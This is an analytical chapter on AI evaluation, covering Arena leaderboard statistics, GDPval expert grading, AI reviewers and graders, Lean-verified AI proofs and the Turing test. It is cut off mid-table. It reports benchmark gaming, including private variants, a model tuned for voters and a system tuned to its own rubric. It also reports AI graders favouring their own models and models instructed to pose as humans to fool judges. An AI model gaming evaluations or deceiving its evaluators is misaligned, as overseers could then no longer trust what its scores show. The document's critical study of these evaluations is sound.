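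Differences between scores can still be good evidence of progress. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, has 1,288 points in the late-2026 table, 238 fewer than the leader. By the formula, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 80% of the time. This suggests that new models are better than old ones, at least at what Arena's visitors ask for. The gap doesn't show that the new model has reached some threshold, or that it matches a person, since no human writes any of the answers.

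The 80% is also a prediction, and probably not a count of actual votes. Two models released more than three years apart have few chances to be compared directly, so the estimate relies on a chain of comparisons through models released in between. If visitors' questions change over that time, those comparisons measure slightly different things. The questions did change in 2026. In March, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it began counting those votes. Arena says these prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more programming.

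Easy prompts can hide progress here, as they do in tests of image models, because the vote depends on taste when both answers are correct. When Arena picked out expert-level prompts in November 2025, they made up only 5.5% of the total. A small rise in the top score might mean that progress has slowed, or that most visitors ask for things last year's models already did well. The choice of prompts also affects the standings at the top. On software prompts alone, Arena (2026) shows Gemini 4 Carbon ahead by 1 point instead of 7.

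### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues tested how few votes somebody would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much removing each single vote would change the gap between two closely ranked models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the whole Bradley–Terry model without them. This refitting confirms the changes they report, but the method may miss other small groups of votes that would have the same effect.

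In an older set of 57,477 votes that Arena had released, removing just two votes (0.003%) moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets strongly affect the fitted scores. A model 400 points ahead of its opponent is expected to win 91% of the time, so a loss lowers its estimated strength ten times as much as a win raises it.

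Huang and colleagues got this result by searching for the two most damaging votes. Removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The two leaders were versions of the same model with nearly equal scores, so their order was already close to a coin toss. The researchers also found that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games would change the top-ranked team. The study gives a strong reason not to care who is first in a close race, but it doesn't show that the gap between 1st and 100th place is unreliable.

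The MT-bench ranking was much sturdier. MT-bench has 80 carefully designed questions, and experts judged the answers. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, to change the leader. They suggest that the expert judges and the better questions may explain this. The questions seem the more likely reason, because the ranking was also fairly sturdy when a language model judged the answers. Changing the leader then required removing 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.67%. Another possible reason is that MT-bench compared only six models, and the top two are less likely to be nearly tied when there are fewer models.

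### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, argued that Arena's own practices favoured a few companies, whereas random error would affect all of them equally. The researchers combined several sources of data covering 2 million battles (Arena's word for its comparisons) and 243 models from 42 providers. Both sides had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and had complained that Arena showed one of them too rarely. Arena makes money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the companies it ranks, and announced $150 million of new investment in January 2026 (LMArena, 2026).

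The most serious charge was that companies could privately test unreleased models under code names, see their scores, and publish only the best one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The highest of 27 scores is probably due partly to luck, as with the choice of image model in the bet. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that nobody has selected the results this way.

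Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and put the gain from selection at about 100 points with ten variants in one passage, but at about 50 points with twenty in another. Arena replied that the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

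A rough calculation supports Arena on the part that is due to luck. With 3,000 votes, a typical error is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would score about 13 points too high. That might raise a model several places near the top of the table, but it is far less than 100 points. To gain 100 points from ten variants, a company would need variants whose scores typically differ from their average by about 65 points.

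Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Arena is right that the scores don't differ significantly, but a company that could publish either one would still publish 1,069. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance alone would not often produce a gap that wide, so voters probably did prefer one version.

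New votes won't remove that kind of difference, and the two sides disagree about whether it is a problem. Arena thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, which is reasonable if the version voters prefer is also the most useful. But Singh and colleagues worry that companies learn to please Arena's voters without making better models, and private testing gives a company many attempts to do that.

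Singh and colleagues also complained that only some companies knew about private testing, and they found no academic lab that used it. Arena pointed out that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It promised to state clearly that any provider could test several variants, and its current rules do so. Since September 2025 it has also labelled the score of a model it tested before release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had also wanted Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. The current rules set no fixed cap, let companies withdraw a variant, and keep the results private.

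#### Who gets shown, and who gets the data

Another charge was that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than other companies'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the start-up Reka's peak was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still mentioned extra appearances for new and leading models. The current rules describe models' chances of appearing as "typically uniform", with adjustments, but no longer give new and leading models as an example.

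Showing some models more often than others need not distort the scores much. A model shown less often has a wider margin of error, but Arena reweights the votes to correct for how often each model appears. Companies whose models appear more often gain a more lasting advantage, because they collect more data on what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

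Arena objected to the claim that open models had received only 8.8%, and gave 40.9% as the true figure. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers don't publish everything about them. Together these make 38.6%, so the two sides' numbers hardly conflict.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training a model with different amounts of it. When they raised its share of the training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That is true, but ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena, and the trained model improved little on other kinds of task. The experiment is decent evidence that a company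 can get better at Arena's questions without getting much better in general, though it doesn't show that any company has done so.

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it had officially listed only 47 as retired. This affects the ranking because a retired model's score depends on the opponents and questions it faced before it was retired, and removing too many models can break the chains of comparisons that connect the rest. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

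### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta tested its 27 private variants just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of these models, Llama 4 Maverick, entered Arena's leaderboard as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the one people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could review them, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

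Surge AI, which had checked the pictures in the image bet, gives an example from the customized version. When someone asked it the time, it wrote a long reply with bold text, several bulleted options and emojis, but did not answer the question.

In November 2026 the downloadable Maverick stood 260th out of 427. Most of the models above it were newer, so a fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Maverick scored 7 to 9 points lower than the two listed versions of that model. Voters may have sincerely liked the customized version, but their votes were not evidence about the model Meta gave to the public.

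Arena now requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena takes the tested one off the leaderboard until it can test the released one.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Meta could tune a model for votes because voters' preferences are partly predictable. They tend to favour long and nicely formatted answers even when these are no more accurate, as Botnation, a chatbot company, explains in its guide to the leaderboard. Arena tries to remove this effect with a correction called style control. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula would be

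$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+\beta d)}}$$

where $d$ measures how much longer model $i$'s answer is, and $\beta$ is the advantage that voters give to length. The computer estimates $\beta$ from all the votes at the same time as the strengths. Take two equally good models, one of which always writes longer answers, and suppose that voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The plain formula would put the wordy model 70 points ahead. If the same preference for length shows up in votes on many other pairs, the corrected formula attributes those 70 points to $\beta$ and gives the two models equal scores.

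Arena uses the same technique for other biases. When it began turning ordinary chats into comparisons in 2026, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each of these biases.

Style control can change a model's rank by about twenty places. In late 2026, a Xiaomi model was 11th in Arena's table without style control and 31st in the default table, which includes it. An OpenAI model moved the other way, from 43rd to 23rd. The tables come from slightly different days, which may account for a place or two. Scores in this part of the ranking are so close together that a correction of 10 or 20 points can move a model that far. Llama 4 Maverick also does better in the table without style control, where it is level with Llama 3.1 405B.

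Neither the corrected table nor the uncorrected one is fully accurate. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, and correcting for length then removes credit for useful content as well as for padding. The strength of the bias also varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on web search differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it turned the correction off for search while it investigated. Correcting for length and formatting also can't offset votes for an answer that is short, plain and confident but wrong.

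Surge AI thinks this last kind of error is common. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, an answer wrongly treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The other answer was correct that the pans hold different amounts, but the voter chose the first, which Surge thinks sounded more confident. In another example, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

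Surge is right about the cake pans, and an error like that is good evidence that at least some voters don't check facts. The 52% is harder to interpret, partly because Surge sells paid human evaluation and so benefits if people lose faith in free votes. If there were no ties, somebody who voted by tossing a coin would disagree with Surge about half the time, so taken literally the figure means that the votes are unrelated to quality as Surge judges it. But Arena's votes are far from random. By the scores in the late-2026 table, the top model would get about 76% of the votes against Llama 4 Maverick, where coin tosses would give it about 50%. Perhaps voters consistently reward things that Surge doesn't value, or perhaps many of the 500 votes were on pairs of similar quality, where two careful readers would often disagree too. The result depends heavily on how Surge picked the votes and how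 it treated ties.

Surge also writes that Arena has no quality control, which is too strong. Deliberate manipulation is a known risk for any open vote, and since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. But this filter can't catch an honest visitor who believes the wrong answer about cake pans. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that counts factual accuracy as well as visitors' preferences (Arena, 2026).

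## Experts comparing AI work with human work

Public votes are unreliable partly because voters don't know the subject or don't check the answers. One remedy is to hire judges who do the work for a living and give them plenty of time. A baker, for example, would probably have caught the mistake about the cake pans. OpenAI hired such judges for GDPval, a test named after gross domestic product (GDP), to compare models' work with that of other professionals. Because it includes human work, GDPval can test the claim that AI is as good as people, which Arena's votes can't.

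Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They picked the mainly computer-based occupations whose workers earn the most in total, such as lawyers and real estate brokers. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or diagram, and the tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

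Another expert from the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and any reference files, then ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them made by a human. Each comparison takes more than an hour. Every model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

### From 47.6% to about 74%

In the first results, from 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts judged its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. In updated results from 2026, several models were above 50% and the best reached roughly 74%.

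Both figures count ties in the model's favour. A model that won 40% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 46% would score 54% on this measure, even though it lost more often than it won. This matters much less at 74%, because the model loses only 26% of comparisons and so wins more often than it loses unless almost half are ties.

If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 points either way. It is larger because the nine comparisons on each task share one request and one human product. If all nine always came out the same, there would be only 220 independent results and the margin would be almost 7 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, so 47.6% might not be different from 50%, but 74% clearly is.

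GDPval gives even stronger evidence that new models are better than old ones. Patwardhan and colleagues report that, leaving out ties, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) beat the human in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5 (2025) did so in 39.0%.

A high score doesn't mean a model can do a lawyer's job. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on knowledge that nobody has written down. The requests also state exactly what the client wants. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out more for itself.

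A win rate also counts every loss equally. Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost and most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. However, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label for work that would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. An employer might well prefer a slightly worse professional who never makes such harmful mistakes.

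### Em dashes and slide decks

The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content, and they admit that some clues remained. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. An expert who recognized a machine's work might have rated it lower out of distrust or higher out of admiration, so it is hard to say which way this biased the results.

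Formatting may matter more. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025) gives the win rates by type of file:

| Type of file | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also got 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. Experts, like Arena's voters, may reward whatever looks nice. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so models may just be worse at those jobs. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask for the same piece of work in several formats.

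Another experiment comes closer to testing the effect of appearance. GPT-5 had been leaving black squares in more than half of its PDFs, so the researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting its work. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. This suggests that layout affects the verdict, although the instructions also told the model to check its work for correctness, which might account for some of the rise. Not all of the effect of layout is bias, since a client who gets a report full of black squares has good reason to complain.

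### What 71% agreement means

When a second group of experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored the model's work over the human's. Disagreement on that scale is normal in GDPval, because inter-rater agreement was 71%.

Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between graders, but fewer than 71% of pairs of graders may have given identical verdicts. They score a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, then subtract the difference between two graders' scores from 1. If one grader prefers the model and the other calls a tie, the pair gets half credit. Agreement would therefore be 71% if, among 100 pairs of verdicts, 60 were identical, 22 combined a tie with a preference, and 18 were opposite.

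To see what this means for a single grader, leave out ties and suppose that one product really is better. Each grader independently picks it with probability $a$. Two graders agree if they are both right or both wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Setting this to 0.71 gives an $a$ of about 0.82, so each grader is wrong nearly one time in five. Among three graders, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

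$$P(\text{majority right}) = a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) \approx 0.92$$

If the three caseworkers judging Marta's letters were this reliable, a majority of them would pick the wrong letter in one or two of the twenty cases.

This calculation depends heavily on the graders making their mistakes independently. Suppose that in 15% of tasks the worse product has such attractive charts that every grader prefers it, so they all agree but are wrong. To keep overall agreement at 71%, each grader must be right about 78% of the time on the other tasks, where the majority is right 88% of the time. Across all tasks, the majority is then right only 75% of the time, although the agreement figure hasn't changed. Hiring a hundred graders wouldn't help much, because even if the majority were right on all the other tasks, it would be right only 85% of the time overall.

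The formula also has a second solution, $a = 0.18$, because graders who are usually wrong agree with one another as often as graders who are usually right. Experienced professionals wouldn't realistically be wrong that often, but the second solution shows why agreement alone can't establish that a panel is correct.

Independent mistakes by graders pull a win rate towards 50%. If graders are right 82% of the time, a model whose work is better on every task will win only 82% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues list the lack of an upper limit as one of GDPval's advantages, because a stronger model's work can always replace the human work as the standard. But if the standard remains human work, the win rate may have a practical limit well below 100%. That limit would rise if models got so far ahead that graders could easily tell which work was better.

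### Agreement beyond chance

GDPval's graders agreed most often about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's, which is surely part of the reason. But some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two graders who each picked the human's work at random seven times out of eight would agree 78% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict, then

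$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It can be very low even when raw agreement is high, as happened in a study of peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected the human reviews written before publication for 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms from these reviews was correct and, if so, whether it mattered and came with enough evidence.

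On the human reviews, two raters agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12 because nearly all the verdicts were the same. If the question was yes-or-no and both raters said "yes" equally often, these figures imply that each said "yes" about 90% of the time, so they would agree about 83% of the time by chance. Out of 100 criticisms, both raters would accept about 83, both would reject about 2, and they would split on the other 15. When one rater rejected a criticism, the other would also reject it only about one time in five.

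Careful raters can still have a low kappa if human reviewers seldom make bad criticisms, because the raters then have few chances to agree about one. We can still trust these raters' view that most of the criticisms were sound, but their opinion of which ones weren't deserves very little weight.

Kim and colleagues also mention a famous experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. That sounds like tossing a coin, but it is better than chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, which is roughly the usual rate, random decisions would lead one to reject three quarters of the other's choices. The table compares the three cases, using that acceptance rate for NeurIPS and treating GDPval as an even choice between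 two options:

| Judges | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists rating human reviews | 84.7% | about 83% | 0.12 |
| NeurIPS committees | about 75% | 62.5% | about 0.33 |
| GDPval graders | 71% | 50% | about 0.42 |

Correcting for chance reverses the order. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa is less directly applicable to GDPval because a tie falls between the other two verdicts. However, weighted kappa can give partial credit for near misses, and it would have made their 71% much easier to interpret.

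### Judging by a list of criteria

Kim and colleagues also compared the quality of AI and human reviews. Raters found 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

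This comparison may favor the models. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms per paper and to support each with quotations. The average human review contained about nine criticisms, some of them no doubt small remarks that would lower its pass rate. The human reviewers were writing for a journal's editors, and nobody had told them that raters would later count their evidence. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.2 can find serious problems in scientific papers, but weaker evidence that an editor would be better off with its review. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

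The same problem is more serious in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026). Li, Mo and colleagues had their AI system and 17 practising audiologists hold consultations with a patient simulated by another AI model. Audiologists, two per consultation, rated the transcripts on 21 items without knowing which came from the AI. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points on a five-point scale.

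The result is too lopsided to be luck, and because the raters were blinded, simple prejudice is unlikely to explain it. But Li and colleagues had developed the system on 73 other cases, scoring each attempt on the same 21 items and turning the feedback into rules for the next one, so it was in effect tuned to the marking scheme. Some of its largest gains were on items that a busy audiologist might skip, such as giving the patient a written plan. Other gains are harder to dismiss. For example, both raters found that the AI had failed to refer a patient onwards appropriately in 1 consultation, compared with 17 for the humans. A fairer test would have used criteria that the developers hadn't seen, and preferably real patients.

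### Models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so GDPval needs about 2,000 hours of professional time for each new model. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained a version of GPT-5 to do the grading. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, which they report is 5 percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another.

The gap looks larger after a correction for chance. If two graders who guessed would agree half the time, the experts' agreement was 21 percentage points above chance and the automated grader's was 16, about three quarters as much. In the two-option model, where the experts are right 82% of the time, the automated grader would be right about 75% of the time. That is probably accurate enough to detect a large improvement between two versions of an AI model. The automated grader is also consistent, though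 it couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required searching the internet.

Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which AI judges do all the grading. In late 2026, *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1,856. If the points work as Arena's do, the judges would prefer the first model's work to the second's 51 times out of 100. AI judges make it practical to compare many models on long tasks soon after the models are released. Hardly anyone could afford to pay professionals to do this.

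However, an AI grader may share the weaknesses of the model it grades, which can make the reasoning circular. OpenAI's grader agreed with the experts less often when it graded work by strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier research in which models favoured their own answers. The problem gets worse if developers use the same kind of model to improve their systems. In one GDPval experiment, GPT-5 made four attempts at each task and another copy of GPT-5 picked the best. Human experts graded the result, so the test was fair, but a GPT-5 grader would have been judging work that GPT-5 had already selected as the best.

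Adding AI judges may not help much, because they tend to notice the same things. Kim and colleagues found a 21% overlap between the criticisms of two AI reviewers, compared with 3% for two humans. A majority vote is more reliable when the judges make different mistakes, and three AI models probably provide fewer independent opinions than three people do.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a faulty proof that GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further reviews by OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but OSVerify, a separate AI checking tool, then found an error that broke it. How a model checks a proof seems to matter, not only which company made the model, because OSVerify ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different case.

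Experts still have to grade a sample of the work from time to time. An automated grader that agreed with professionals about 2025 models might be much worse at judging 2026 models, whose mistakes are harder to see.

### Panels that check a proof

Mathematics appears to avoid the need to rely on a judge's taste, because a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians write the proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. According to an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, an OpenAI model proved on September 9, 2026 that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, and OpenAI had the Lean version by October 16. Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. "Exists" here means roughly that the theory is mathematically well defined, and proving this is half of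 one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics.

OpenAI announced the result on October 26 and asked five outside physicists to examine it. They said on November 10 that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had compared about a million lines of Lean code with the problem the code was supposed to solve. The model had also written a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which the physicists did not claim to understand fully.

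A panel can accept a proof without understanding all of it if a computer does part of the checking. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for the judges was whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced.

Lean can accept a proof that doesn't prove the intended theorem. If somebody sets out to prove something about all even numbers but accidentally defines "even" as "divisible by four", Lean will accept a proof that covers only multiples of four. The committee therefore checked, as Douglas and colleagues had reported a week earlier, that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills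 theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

OpenAI had already run into a similar difficulty with the solution it released in September to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The computer couldn't detect the mismatch because it checks only the code.

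Papers written in ordinary language without such a check are riskier. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. OpenAI's own review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held in the corrected papers.

People can disagree about what a proof achieved even when it is correct and proves the right theorem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI hasn't solved half of the prize problem. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, and Woit thinks OpenAI's proof is of this weak kind. More Lean code wouldn't settle the dispute, which is about what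 the problem requires. Jaffe's opinion should carry a lot of weight, and he was one of the five physicists who accepted the proof. But OpenAI had chosen the panel, and outsiders couldn't read the long version of the proof until November 25.

The committee did object that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that OpenAI had assigned its expert groups to make sure earlier researchers got credit. Scientific American reports the same complaint about two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release. Experts said these results used ideas from recent papers without citing them, although OpenAI had told the press that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

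Who deserves credit for the methods in a proof affects how much the proof can tell us about AI, because inventing a method takes a different ability from completing one that somebody else invented. According to Mint, the Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten calls the result a very important milestone, but he sees no such earlier work to build on for the other half of the problem. He believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the first half by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof is strong evidence that AI can carry out a very long and difficult argument, but weaker evidence that it can think of a new one.

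## Judges who try to tell machine from human

GDPval's graders were supposed to ignore who had made each piece of work, but the judge's only task in a Turing test is to find that out. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test as a game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). It was meant to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called too meaningless to discuss.

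In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of an interrogator's sight and type their answers to questions, so that their voices don't reveal who is who. The interrogator tries to identify the woman, while the man tries to cause a mistake. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

Strictly, the machine has to do as well as a human impostor, so if interrogators catch the human impostor 65% of the time, they must catch the machine no more often than that. Most researchers now use a simpler game in which a person and a machine both try to seem human. The machine passes if judges pick the real person no more than half the time.

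Some contest organizers have used a much lower pass mark, requiring a program to fool only 30% of its judges. This figure comes from Turing's prediction, in the same paper, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Aaronson stresses in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News* that Turing never made this the condition for passing.

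*Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which over 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, then guessed which it was. They were right in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against bots, so the bots fooled them 40% of the time, well above 30%. But if half the games were against bots, players must have recognized real people about 76% of the time, which means they judged bots to be human much less often than they did real people.

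### The terms of the 2002 bet

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, tried to settle such details in advance. In 2002 they bet $20,000, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. Their bet is number 1 on Long Bets, a site run by the nonprofit Long Now Foundation. They spent months negotiating the rules, which they published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

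A three-person committee organizes the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. The Long Now Foundation fills any seat they can't. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils, people who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.

Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours apiece, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life stories. The computer passes if it meets two conditions:

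- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the foils.

The ranking guards against generous judges, because a judge who can't decide may call all four candidates human but can't rank all four highest.

A computer that nobody could distinguish from a person would still fail the ranking condition almost half the time. If each judge ranked the four candidates at random, the computer would meet this second condition in 9 trials out of 16, or 56% of the time, based on a count of all possible rankings. Without ties, which count in the computer's favour, it would pass exactly half the time.

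Kurzweil and Kapor required at least three trials per session but didn't specify how many the computer has to pass, and that omission could easily decide the bet. If the trials are independent, the same perfect imitator would meet the ranking condition at least once in three trials 92% of the time, at least twice 59% of the time, and all three times 18% of the time. It would also have to fool two judges in those trials.

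The committee has to fill this gap and several others. It writes the instructions for judges and foils, chooses the equipment, works out how to prevent cheating, and decides how to break its own deadlocks. Most importantly, it uses "its best judgment" to choose the judges and foils. The judges could be chatbot specialists or people who have hardly used one, and foils who write oddly would make the computer's task easier.

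Kurzweil and Kapor can change the general rules only if they both agree. If either is unavailable, the committee can change them. The only grounds for a change are that the rules are inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or in conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. The definition of a human may need revising, because it excludes anyone whose intelligence machines have enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". Taken literally, that would leave very few people to serve as judges in 2029. The committee could sensibly read it as a ban on getting help during the test.

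### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at the Royal Society in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. According to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, it convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute online chats.

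Goostman's result counts as a pass only under the 30% threshold, and barely. A program that fools a quarter of all judges in the long run would still fool 10 or more out of 30 about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that Goostman's true rate was above 30%. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) objects that the judges identified the program correctly almost 70% of the time, when a pass requires them to do no better than chance. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* proposes a much stricter standard, a machine that nobody could tell from a real pen pal over a lifetime.

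Kurzweil didn't think he had won his bet, although people congratulated him. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014), he argued that five minutes were too short and that the chatbot's character was a hidden restriction, since judges excuse odd answers from a child writing in a second language. He published his own chat with the program, in which he asked how many marbles were in a bowl after he had added two to two. Goostman answered "Not too many" and claimed to have forgotten the number. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kapor replied "Not at all" when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet.

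The two sides of a bet rarely agree so readily about a disputed result. Kurzweil stood to gain from accepting the result, so his rejection is especially good evidence that Goostman was weak.

### Passing with a persona

The next famous pass was much more convincing. Jones and Bergen released their first results in 2025 and described the experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each judge typed messages to a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The judges and human witnesses were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

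Some models received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received only a notice that they were in a Turing test, an instruction to convince the judge that they were human, and some useful background facts. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could spot a weak program. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new Prolific workers. The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the program as the human.

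| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
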